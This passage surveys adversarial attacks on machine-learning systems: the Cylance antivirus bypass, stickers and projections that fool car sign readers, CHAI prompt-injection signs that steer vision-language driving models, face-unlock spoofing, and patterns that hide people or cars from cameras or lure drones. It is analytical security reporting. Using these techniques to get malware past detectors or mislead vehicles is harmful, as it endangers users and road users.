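Proofpoint rated the flaw low in severity, at 3.7 out of 10. It replied that the copied score was intermediate and didn't directly decide what to block, and that the engine handled only spam, not viruses. It also updated its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would go out of date, although this helps only if the updates change the words that matter. Most customers also used a newer engine that scored mail differently for each recipient. Graham-Cumming's inbox had similar protection in 2004, when words that worked on his filter were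 of little use against anyone else's.

It is unclear how much mail the attack would have got through. AVID (2023), an entry in a public database of AI flaws, says that the researchers bypassed the live system but gives no success rate. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official record, doesn't give one either. It classifies the flaw as an "Incorrect Comparison", a category for code that compares two things wrongly. Proofpoint recommended rejecting mail for nonexistent addresses and, optionally, leaving the scores out of the headers. These fixes stop outsiders from collecting scores, but they don't change how the filter evaluates words.

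### Programs that still have to run

Antivirus products face a similar opponent, but a malicious program is harder to alter than a message or a picture. An attacker can make any pixel slightly brighter and still have a picture. A program file contains instructions and data in set places, and changing one byte can stop it from working. For a malicious file x, the attacker needs a file x′ that satisfies two conditions:

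score(x′) is on the harmless side of the threshold, and x′ does the same thing as x when it runs.

The gradient helps only with the first condition. It also points to changes that are impossible in a real file, such as giving a program 5.007 sections. Many detectors also give the network a list of measurements computed from the file, rather than the file itself, so the attacker then has to find a working file that produces the measurements they want.

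Changes to malware don't have to be small, though, because nobody looks at a program's bytes before running it. Attackers can leave the working parts alone and add material that the program never uses, much as spammers add words below the sales pitch. PromptRiskDB also describes how researchers used the gradient of a stand-in model to alter malware files without removing their harmful content. Most of the altered files got past the target antimalware model.

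The best-documented case involves CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that BlackBerry's Cylance division sold to companies. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini reverse-engineered it. The two ran Skylight Cyber, a small security firm in Sydney, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The product converted each program to 7,000 measurements, such as the number of sections and the date stamp. A neural network turned these into a score from −1 for the most malicious files to 1 for the most harmless. It had two middle layers of 256 units each, and so about 1.9 million weights. The network shipped with the product, so once the researchers had worked out how the software loaded it, they had white-box access and could have Cylance's own code score any file.

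Skylight also found a second mechanism, which compared each file with a few dozen known families of programs and accepted or rejected close matches regardless of the network's score. Skylight suspected that Cylance had added it to correct the main network's mistakes. Disguising malware as one of the trusted programs looked hopeless, because a match depended on thousands of measurements, some of them very hard to change.

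The list of trusted programs was still a useful clue because it included a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had also retrained the main network to accept the game, in which case the network might have learned to treat anything resembling it as harmless. Many of the 7,000 measurements depended only on which pieces of text a file contained, and text is easy to add. The researchers copied text from the game onto the end of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, and its score rose from −852 to 999 on the product's logged scale of −1,000 to 1,000. The added text did not trigger the override, as the bias was in the network itself.

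Skylight reported that the method worked on all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019. In a set of 384 malicious files, 340 (88.54%) passed as harmless. Skylight also ran altered files on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing else in the product stopped them. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that tracks software flaws, reports that Cylance's internal test found a success rate of 50%. The notice doesn't explain the difference, but it points out that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

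Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019, the day Cylance learned of them, and Cylance sent out a patch three days later. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the method was a "universal bypass", saying it defeated one component in certain circumstances. The company removed the measurements that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the network to detect when a few measurements had too much influence. It then asked SE Labs, a testing company, to try the same technique and some others on the new version. BlackBerry's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019) reported that the product had caught every altered file, but did not give the number of files.

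On 7 September, Skylight wrote that the method still worked on the home edition and that it could not check the company edition. The SE Labs result covered only the company edition, so the two don't conflict. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the text Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder to find. It also thought that the remaining measurements almost certainly left enough room for tampering. It based that judgement partly on attacks against image and face recognition, and acknowledged that there was no public evidence on whether the structure of files made deception harder. It advised makers to keep older methods, such as signatures of known malware, alongside the network.

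The notice also warned that Skylight's method of finding a product's weak measurements would probably work on other machine-learning products. To find them, Skylight had to reverse engineer code that Cylance had obscured. SpecterOps' *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026) describes using a language model for this sort of analysis of a commercial security product.

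## Traffic signs and driver assistance

In the image-recognition experiments, the attacker usually gave the network a digital file with altered pixels. A car takes its own pictures, so an outsider can change only what is in front of the camera, such as a road sign. The sign appears larger in each frame as the car approaches, and the software gets many chances to read it correctly.

### From windscreen to dashboard

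A camera behind the windscreen typically takes about 20 pictures, or frames, a second. The classifiers described earlier are designed for pictures that the object fills, but a car's software first has to find the sign among trees, shopfronts and other vehicles. Programs that find and name objects are called detectors, and Wang and colleagues describe two designs. A one-stage detector such as YOLO predicts the positions and labels of all objects in a single pass, which makes it fast. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first picks out regions that might contain something and then classifies each one, which tends to be more accurate. Both designs give each candidate object a score, and the software ignores candidates that score too low. An attacker can therefore hide a stop sign just by lowering its score, without making it resemble anything else.

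The software normally combines results from several frames before it acts, so that a single bad frame doesn't make the car brake. Many cars only show the sign on the dashboard, but some also adjust their speed. In the cars that Wang's team tested, a new speed limit appeared when the car was halfway past the sign, because the limit applies from there on, while a stop sign appeared before the car reached it. A misread speed limit is more dangerous in a car whose cruise control follows it than in one that only displays it, because a driver can ignore a wrong number on the dashboard.

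### One pattern for many views

The smallest changes that fool a classifier don't survive printing. A printer can't reproduce a brightness change of 0.007 accurately, and a camera may not record it. A sign 40 feet away also covers only a sixty-fourth as many pixels as it does at 5 feet, so fine detail disappears. In early tests, altered pictures often stopped fooling classifiers after a slight change of angle or lighting, which suggested that real systems might not be at risk.

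Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got around this by designing the pattern for many views at once. Let x be the original surface of an object, x′ the altered surface, and t(x′) the picture that a camera gets from one randomly chosen viewpoint. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximises the average, over many views t, of

log P(wrong label | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)).

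As in Szegedy's search, one term favours the attacker's chosen label and the other penalises visible changes, with λ setting the balance.

Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 99% from straight ahead but only 1% from four other angles. Its average logarithm is −3.69. A second pattern that manages 60% from all five angles averages −0.51, so the search prefers it, although it is weaker from the front. (The same averaging later let Athalye break the defence that resized pictures at random.)

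For solid objects, the team simulated the camera. With a fixed viewpoint and lighting, each simulated pixel is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface, so the attacker can trace the network's gradient back to the surface. Each step used 40 views, at least eight of them new. The simulation covered every rotation, brightness from half to double, camera noise, and 3D-printing colour errors of up to 30%.

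The result was a plastic turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints. It gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised the turtle in two. It also labelled a baseball as an espresso, as the team intended, in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The team had white-box access to the classifier, and the method is not guaranteed to work for views outside the simulated range. Widening that range generally requires a more visible pattern.

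In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues applied a similar idea to full-sized road signs. They argued that simulation alone could miss some physical effects, so they combined it with photographs of real signs from various distances and angles. They also added a penalty for colours a printer couldn't reproduce, and confined the changes to chosen parts of the sign. To find those parts, they first let the program alter the whole sign while favouring a few strong changes over many weak ones. The changes clustered where the classifier was most sensitive. They then repeated the search, limiting the changes to patches in those places, shaped to look like graffiti.

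The team built two classifiers to attack and knew all their weights. One recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. Black and white stickers made it classify a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions in the lab test, which ranged from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The margin was sometimes small. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%. Stickers that formed words, to resemble ordinary graffiti, worked from only two thirds of the positions.

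For the road test, the team filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph. The classifier gave the answer the team wanted in 84.8% of the sampled frames. On the second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, similar stickers succeeded in 80% of the positions tested in the lab and 87.5% of the sampled frames.

The researchers measured these rates after cropping every picture around the sign by hand, which would not happen in a car. With looser cropping, the stickers made the first classifier give the wrong answer the researchers had chosen about 70% of the time, and the second about 60%. The phone only recorded video, so nothing in the car reacted to the sign.

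### Tests on real cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested altered signs on a production car. They worked for the automotive security unit of Harman International, a supplier of car electronics. They could see only the sign reader's final output, which they recorded from the car's internal network, so they designed the signs to fool their own classifiers and relied on the attack transferring to the car's. They kept the changes to shades of grey, so that an altered speed-limit sign looked worn or faded.

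The team expected fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer, so they would have had to print hundreds. To avoid this, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from different angles, and ran the photographs through another classifier. Only about 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views. The team picked a smaller set of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert.

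About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap. The printed signs had been heavily selected, so an altered sign picked at random would be much less likely to work. The team also counted an unplanned reaction, in which the sign reader froze for about a minute. The team did not name the car, give its model year or report a reply from the maker.

Tencent's Keen Security Lab had much closer access when it examined a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. It reverse-engineered the car's programs and reported its findings in 2019. Morgulis and colleagues summarise those on vision. A noisy image on a screen in front of the car started the automatic wipers, which relied on a camera to detect rain. Heavily blurring a lane marking could stop the car from detecting it, and stickers on the road could make it detect a lane that wasn't there, although Morgulis's team noted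 that nobody had yet shown this in real driving conditions. Tesla replied that this wasn't a realistic concern, because drivers can take over at any time and should always be ready to.

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee reported that a single strip of black tape, used to lengthen the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, made the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, read the sign as 85. With cruise control set to follow the sign, the car began to speed up until the driver braked. The researchers first designed patterns on their own classifier, then simplified them by trial and error on the camera, which they treated as a black box. They told Tesla and Mobileye in autumn 2019, and neither company planned to change the existing system. Mobileye said its newer cameras handled such cases and argued that the altered sign could confuse a person.

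*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can fool driver assistance without touching anything on the road. The team projected pictures of people and signs onto roads and other surfaces, and a Tesla Model X (computer hardware versions 2.5 and 3) treated a projected pedestrian as real. A stop sign shown for about half a second in a digital billboard advertisement could also make the car stop. The attack needed no knowledge of the network because the projected image looked like the real object. The attack also fooled a Mobileye 630 Pro, a warning device that owners add to existing cars. Mobileye saw no flaw, as the device had been shown a picture of a sign and had recognised it. Tesla declined to comment on the stop-sign results because the researchers had switched on an experimental feature.

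### Two successes in thirty combinations

Each of these tests involved one or two products, and the researchers had usually been looking for an attack that worked. Wang's team instead tried published attacks on four cars from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. By agreement with the makers, the team does not reveal which four it used or which car gave which result.

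Wang's team chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between networks in physical tests: a 2018 version of Eykholt's stickers designed for detectors, and attacks by Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). None of the code was public, so the team rebuilt all three attacks from the papers and the original researchers' advice. They designed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which made five targets. The team tested all 30 combinations of target, attack and surrogate three times each on a sunny rooftop car park.

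The attack worked all three times in two of the 30 combinations and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would do best. Jia's had the highest, 89.8%, but failed on every car, while Eykholt's had the lowest, 18.9%, but achieved one of the two successes. Both successes were against stop-sign detection in the same car, and no attack worked on that car's speed-limit reader. The team told all four makers about its results, but the paper does not report their replies.

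Wang's team estimates that the results apply to at least a third of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts all sales by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four. The car park also limited the speed to 5 mph, which gave the cars more time than usual to detect each sign. Even so, the 28 complete failures are hard to reconcile with the idea that anybody can print a sticker that hides a sign from most cars.

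### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang's team found one likely reason in how the cars store signs. The team showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically discards an object within three seconds of losing it. These cars instead kept the sign's type and position until they had passed it, which the team calls spatial memorisation.

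It means that a hiding attack has to succeed every time the car might register the sign, because one correct reading is enough. For a fake sign, one success is enough for the attacker. If the attack has a success rate of f₁ to fₘ at m separate moments, and the moments are independent, then

chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

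Suppose a car has ten chances to register a sign and an attack works 90% of the time at each. To hide a real sign, the attack must work all ten times, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The car misses a fake sign only if the attack fails all ten times, which has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Even an attack that works only 10% of the time at each chance would make the car register a fake sign in 65% of approaches.

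The number of chances a car has to recognise a sign depends on how far away it can detect the sign, how fast it is going and how long each attempt takes. At 30 mph a car covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, so it would get ten chances if each took about 0.22 seconds. A faster car gets fewer chances, which helps someone trying to hide the sign from it.

The formula treats the ten moments as independent, which is a simplification. A camera's view changes little in a fifth of a second, so a pattern that works at one moment will probably work at the next, and glare that spoils it once may spoil it for the whole approach. This makes hiding a sign easier than the formula implies, and faking one harder. In the extreme case, where the pattern either works at all ten moments or fails at all ten, both attacks would work 90% of the time.

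Wang's team used these formulas to recalculate the success of the three hiding attacks from outdoor measurements at up to 30 metres. The "all frames" columns give the ordinary average, and the "with memory" columns give the result if the car remembers any sign it registers.

| Attack | Known network, all frames | Known network, with memory | Six other networks, all frames | Six other networks, with memory |
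|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

On the known network, Eykholt's attack hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. An average across distances obscures this difference, which matters because a car that remembers signs needs to detect the sign in only one range. Zhao's team also designed a fake sign, which by the ordinary average appeared about a third as effective as the team's hiding attack on a known network. When the car remembers signs, the fake becomes the more effective attack, succeeding 87.6% of the time. These results are calculated, and Wang's team did not test fake signs on its four cars.

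Memory doesn't explain all of the car results either. The one car that did not store signs it had detected resisted every attack, while the car that two attacks fooled did store stop signs. The makers' networks presumably differ from the surrogates in ways that affect the results as much as memory does, but no one outside the companies can check.

### Signs that give orders

Some researchers now want to use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, in cars. Their broad training might help a car handle situations its designers never anticipated. DriveLM, one such system, sends views from six cameras to a model, asks it a series of questions about the scene, and ends with an action such as "stop" or "turn left". The model can read any writing in view and may treat it as an instruction. Using a sign to give the model instructions is a physical form of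 prompt injection. Unlike a sticker attack, it works because the network reads the sign correctly.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, tested whether a sign with written instructions could control a car's driving model. Holding up a sign that told the car to go often failed, because the model detected pedestrians and stopped. Changing the colours of the same sign could be enough to make the car go, so the team searched for effective wording and colours together. A language model proposed short phrases, was given the results from a set of street pictures, and proposed more, up to a list of ten. A second program then tried random combinations of phrase, lettering colour and background, and concentrated its next attempts around the most successful ones. The attackers couldn't see the target model's weights,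 but they could query it and knew the standing instructions it received with each picture.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the driver, the signs produced the attackers' chosen action in 81.8% of the driving tests. On street pictures that the search hadn't used, GPT-4o gave the attackers' answer 81.9% of the time with a sign and 2.1% without one. InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, gave it in 51.3% of the new pictures with a sign and 33.1% without one. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better reading. If so, the attack may get easier as models get better at reading, unless they also get better at judging which signs to follow.

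Wording mattered more than colour. In tests where the goal was to make the car proceed, well-chosen phrases in plain colours worked 66% of the time, and adding the best colours raised this to 84%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English could also work, so a passer-by might not understand what the sign was for.

The team also printed signs for a small robot vehicle with another robot parked in its path. GPT-4o's answer was to proceed in 87.8% of pictures when the sign was on the parked robot, 92.5% when the sign stood to one side, and 4.3% when there was no sign. One answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended it because the sign suggested it was safe. The street tests used still pictures, and both models were general-purpose, with no special training for driving. The team did not test any cars on sale, and Wang's results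 show how much can change between a research system and a commercial one.

Making the model ignore all writing would stop the attack, but the model could then miss real road signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) illustrates both dangers with edited photographs of real streets. In the first example, the user tells the car to drive ahead, but the model turns right because a billboard advertisement contains an arrow and the words for a right turn. In the second, the model drives past a "Road Closed" sign. The paper proposes adding a check on whether a sign is relevant and safe to follow. With this check, the model chose the right action in both examples.

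A car could instead accept instructions only from people it can identify. Burbano's team thinks this could work for a smart speaker that can recognize the members of a household, but not on a public road, where a car has to obey a road worker it has never seen.

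## Face unlock, surveillance cameras and camera drones

A phone with face unlock has to recognise one person and reject everyone else. Comparing pixels doesn't work, because the same face produces very different pixels in sunlight and in a dark bedroom.

### A face as a list of numbers

Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe the usual steps in face verification. A detector finds the face in the picture, and the software rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. This alignment alone raised the accuracy of one well-known system, FaceNet, from 98.87% to 99.63%. A neural network then converts the aligned face to a list of numbers, and the software compares that list with the one it stored when the owner set up the phone. Training adjusts the network's weights so that photographs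 of the same person give similar lists and photographs of different people give different ones.

In a simplified example, a phone stores the list (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) for its owner. Real lists often have 128 or 512 numbers. The distance between this list and a new one is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

| New photograph | List | Distance from the stored list |
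|---|---|---|
| Owner in daylight | (0.3, 0.6, 0.5) | 0.14 |
| Owner's sister | (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.35 |
| Owner in a dim room | (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) | 0.37 |
| Stranger | (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.85 |

If the phone accepts any distance below 0.40, it unlocks for the owner in both photographs, but also for her sister. Lowering the limit to 0.30 keeps the sister out, but also locks out the owner in a dim room. No limit gets all four right, so the maker has to decide which mistake is worse.

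An attacker can try to fool face unlock in three ways. They can show the camera a fake of the owner's face, such as a photograph or a mask. They can wear a computed pattern on their own face that makes the network produce the wrong output. Or they can bypass the camera and feed the software a video. Kilany and Mahfouz group eyeglasses with masks and replayed videos because all of them are tricks performed in front of the camera. But masks and computed patterns need different fixes, because a mask works by looking like the owner, while a computed pattern exploits errors in the network.

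### Photographs and masks

A good photograph of the owner should produce a list of numbers close to the one produced by the owner's face, so a phone that unlocks for a photograph has matched the face correctly. It lacks a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. Some checks require the user to blink or turn their head. Others look for signs of paper or a screen, or measure depth, which a flat photograph doesn't have. More accurate matching doesn't solve this problem. Kilany and Mahfouz report that accuracy on one standard collection of faces rose from 97% to above 99.8%, but that collection is used to test whether two photographs show the same person, not whether either was taken from a live face.

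Apple's Face ID, introduced on the iPhone X in 2017, projects more than 30,000 infrared dots onto the face to measure its shape. Apple estimated that a random person would have about a one in a million chance of unlocking someone else's phone, and the phone asks for a passcode after five failed attempts. Within days of the launch, the Vietnamese security company Bkav showed an iPhone X being unlocked with a mask. The mask had a 3D-printed frame, a silicone nose and printed images of the eyes, and Bkav said the materials cost about $150. Later that month Bkav showed a second mask, made with stone powder and infrared pictures of the eyes.

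Bkav published videos but no success rate. Making a mask required detailed measurements of the owner's face, and Bkav thought the likely targets were business and political leaders rather than ordinary users. Apple declined to comment and referred reporters to its description of how Face ID works. The demonstration doesn't contradict the one-in-a-million figure, which didn't cover masks.

In 2019, researchers from Tencent attacked a different part of Face ID, the check that the owner is looking at the phone. They stuck black and white tape on the lenses of a pair of glasses and put the glasses on the owner, and Face ID accepted the tape as open eyes. The attack requires the owner to be asleep or unconscious and not wake up when someone puts the glasses on them.

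Many Android phones were much easier to fool because they used only the ordinary front camera. In 2019, the Dutch consumer group Consumentenbond reported that a photograph unlocked 42 of the 110 phones it tested (38%). In 2023, the British group Which? reported that a photograph printed on ordinary office paper unlocked 19 of 48 recent models (40%), including some from Samsung, Motorola, Nokia and Xiaomi, but no iPhones. The two groups tested different models, so these shares don't show a trend, but the problem was still common four years later. Samsung's instructions warn that face recognition is less secure than a PIN.

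Google's rules for Android now sort face and fingerprint readers into classes, partly by how often fakes fool them. The strongest class allows fakes to succeed at most 7% of the time, and the middle class 20%. A reader in the weakest class can unlock the phone but can't approve a payment in a banking app through Android's standard system. Google's Pixel phones have met the strongest standard since the Pixel 8 of 2023, using an ordinary front camera without a depth sensor. Phones on sale in 2025 still ranged from iPhones with infrared depth sensing to cheap models in the weakest class, so whether a photograph can open a phone with face unlock depends heavily on the model.

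### Video that never passed through the camera

The best-documented fraud against a face check used animated photographs rather than a mask. According to Chinese press reports from 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai charged two men who had been deceiving a government tax service since 2018. The men bought high-resolution photographs and personal details of other people, then used software to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. They used a modified phone to feed this video to the tax service's software in place of pictures from the camera. With the stolen identities, they registered a shell company and issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan, or $76 million.

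The blinking and nodding were presumably meant to pass a liveness check. Such a check relies on the pictures coming from the phone's camera, but an attacker who controls the phone may be able to substitute others. The company running the service can look for signs of a modified phone, or flash random colours on the phone's screen and check that they reflect off the face. A phone's own lock is harder to attack this way, because a thief would have to tamper with the phone before unlocking it. The reports give the value of the invoices but not the number of failed attempts, so we can't tell from them how reliable the method was.

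### Glasses with a computed pattern

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues published the best-known attack with a pattern on a real face in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). Their patterned eyeglass frames made a network misidentify the wearer. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), they printed the pattern, cut it out and stuck it on a real pair of glasses. The attacker could try to stop the network from recognising them (dodging) or make it identify them as a particular other person (impersonation).

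The team used white-box access to compute the pattern. Let x be a photograph of the attacker, r the change to the pixels covered by the frames, and l the identity that the attacker wants. The search minimises

the sum of error(x + r, l) over several photographs x, plus κ₁ · V(r) + κ₂ · P(r).

Using several photographs keeps the pattern from depending on one exact pose. V(r) is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and cameras tend to blur such differences. P(r) is a penalty for unprintable colours, like the one Eykholt's team later used for road signs. κ₁ and κ₂ set the weight of each penalty.

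Lujo Bauer, one of the researchers, wore one pair of the glasses and passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the pictures. Success rates for other combinations of wearer and target ranged from about 16% to 100%. The team took the pictures indoors, away from windows, to keep the light steady. The networks in these tests had to match each face to one of only 10 or 143 people. A phone compares a face with one stored list and can reject the face, which makes impersonation harder, and a depth sensor would not detect the printed colours.

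*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) adds that Sharif's team also fooled a commercial face recognition system into accepting one person as another, without knowing how the system worked inside. That test used altered digital pictures, not printed frames on a person's face. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a second neural network to design the frames, partly because the first ones looked odd. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes other ways to put a pattern on a face, including a sticker on the forehead and light from a projector.

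Newer networks are harder to fool in this way, at least with patterns that people could paint on themselves. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) searched for stripes and chevrons that would stop ten face recognition networks from recognising the wearer. They varied only the width, angle and colours, so that anyone could copy the patterns with face paint. In simulation, the best chevrons cut the accuracy of one version of FaceNet to 0.6%. TransFace, which uses a newer design called a transformer, was still right 36.4% of the time with the most effective pattern against it, and 70.8% when the team limited the colours to a fixed set. In 1,120 photographs of 20 real people, the patterns worked less well than in simulation, but the simulation had mostly predicted which patterns and networks would do best.

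### Cameras that look for any person or car

Surveillance cameras often only have to detect people or vehicles, without identifying individuals. Hiding a person or vehicle from the detector, like hiding a stop sign, only requires lowering the score the detector assigns to it.

In 2019, engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium did this with a colourful printed patch hung from the neck, as the World Economic Forum's *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (2019) reported. Cloth is harder to use than cardboard because it folds. A later T-shirt pattern allowed for the folds and hid its wearer from the YOLOv2 detector in 57% of video frames. As with a hidden stop sign, though, one correct detection can be enough to defeat the attack.

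In the most publicised recent attempt, a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in one of the security researcher Bill Swearingen's patterns drove past a Flock Safety roadside camera. Flock's cameras photograph passing vehicles and record the number plate, make, colour and visible damage, so that police can search for them later. The company says it serves more than 5,000 communities and 4,500 police agencies, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news report *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*. Swearingen presented the test in August 2026 at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he said it had proved the pattern effective.

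Swearingen's program, noRecognition, draws a pattern, tests it on detection software, and keeps changing it until the software no longer finds the object. He told TechSpot that his patterns could defeat all 11 algorithms he had tried. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that he can beat any single model but is still looking for one pattern that beats many at once. A driver would need such a pattern, because they can't choose which model the next camera uses.

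Assodigitale's Italian report *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* describes the limits that the project itself states. The project's 31.7 million tests were digital, with simulated printing and photography and full access to the models' weights. On a detector extracted from a real camera, the best pattern prevented detection in 148 of 240 cases, or 61.7%. The project had not published the Flock camera's alert logs, and Centrum.cz found no independent audit. Swearingen also had a commercial interest, as his Kickstarter campaign for patterned clothing raised more than $40,000 against a goal of $5,000.

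A video released in September showed weaker results. Donut Media, the car channel that had helped with the test, filmed the Yaris at several stages, and Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes the results. When the car had no wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with over 90% confidence. It still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to respond only when the team also covered the windows. Carscoops doesn't mention a run with the windows covered in plain vinyl, so hiding the glass may have contributed as much as the pattern.

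Outsiders can check only a video of one car and one camera, made by the researcher's partner. It supports the claim that a fully covered car can sometimes escape a Flock camera. Swearingen's own account is the only source for the claims about other cameras and about the patterns he keeps private so that camera makers can't train on them.

TechSpot reports that a car with the pattern still appears in the footage and loses only the automatic label, and Assodigitale says that the system kept the video at DEF CON. Anyone who watches the recording can see the car, but a search of the database won't find it. Carscoops, however, quotes Swearingen as saying that the camera doesn't save a photo below 75% confidence. Both accounts may be true if the camera keeps general video for a while and saves individual photos only when it detects a vehicle, but none of the reports confirms this.

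Patterns of this kind also go out of date. An operator can update a detector overnight, and the owner of a wrapped car then has to buy another wrap. According to Assodigitale, Adam Harvey, who designed make-up and hairstyles to evade face detection in 2010, now warns that those looks no longer work.

### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

Some camera drones can automatically follow a person. The user marks the person on a screen, and the drone keeps that first picture as a template. In each new frame, a neural network looks for the region that best matches the template and draws a box around it. The drone turns to keep the box in the centre and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone treats this as the person moving away and follows.

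*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) uses an umbrella printed with a pattern to attack drones that follow a person. When the person opens the umbrella towards it, the drone's neural network locks onto a small part of the pattern instead of the whole person. The drone then flies closer until that part looks as big as the person did at the start.

An object's apparent size is proportional to 1/d, where d is its distance. If the drone starts at distance d₀ and the new box covers a fraction s of the person's original size, the drone stops where

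s/d = 1/d₀, so d = s × d₀.

A box half the proper size halves the distance, for example from 12 metres to 6. To bring the drone closer still, the team designed patterns with smaller targets nested inside larger ones. As the drone approaches, the camera captures more detail and the box shrinks again.

The team, at the University of California, Irvine, first tested this on four tracking networks to which it had white-box access. For safety, someone carried the drone forward by hand. The team had printed nested patterns for two of the networks, and against those two the umbrella brought the drone within half a metre from all seven starting distances. The simpler patterns never brought it that close, although most brought it within 6 metres every time.

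The team ran black-box tests on three commercial drone models, flying each ten times. Only one of the team's umbrellas worked on them. A flight counted as a crash if the drone came within half a metre, close enough to hit with the umbrella.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already within range | already within range | 60% |
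| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already within range | already within range | 80% |

A net gun has a range of roughly nine metres, and the team caught a Mini 4 Pro with one. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack the Mini's checks on whether tracking has gone wrong. The different starting distances may explain the crashes equally well. By the formula above, a drone that starts at 2 metres crashes if the box shrinks to a quarter of its proper size, while one that starts at 12 metres crashes only if it shrinks to about 4%. The crash rates are also uncertain because each model made only ten flights. Six crashes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%.

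The umbrella that worked had one of the simpler patterns, which looks rather like a standing person. It may have worked more because a small picture of a person looks like a person far away than because of a hidden flaw in the drones' networks. In the team's tests of transfer between networks, this pattern also did better than the nested ones, which were more closely tailored to a single network. However, a picture of a person isn't enough by itself. Umbrellas with cropped photographs of the tracked person did worse on average than the nested patterns on known networks, and much worse when the person and place were new.

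Existing defences look for boxes that move or change shape in ways that don't fit the object. One, PercepGuard, raised an alarm for 60.7% of the ordinary FlyTrap attacks. When the team redesigned the pattern to keep the box shaped like a pedestrian, the figure fell to 2.8%. Xie and colleagues told both manufacturers about the flaw before publishing but don't report a reply. They point out that the umbrella could help someone escape a stalker's drone, and could equally help a criminal bring down a police drone.

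### Flashes that spoil the picture

The cameras above all recorded what was in front of them, but Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, found a way to damage the picture before any detector receives it. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR), which combines several exposures taken in quick succession, short ones for the bright parts of a scene and long ones for the dark parts. HDR works only if the light stays the same from one exposure to the next.

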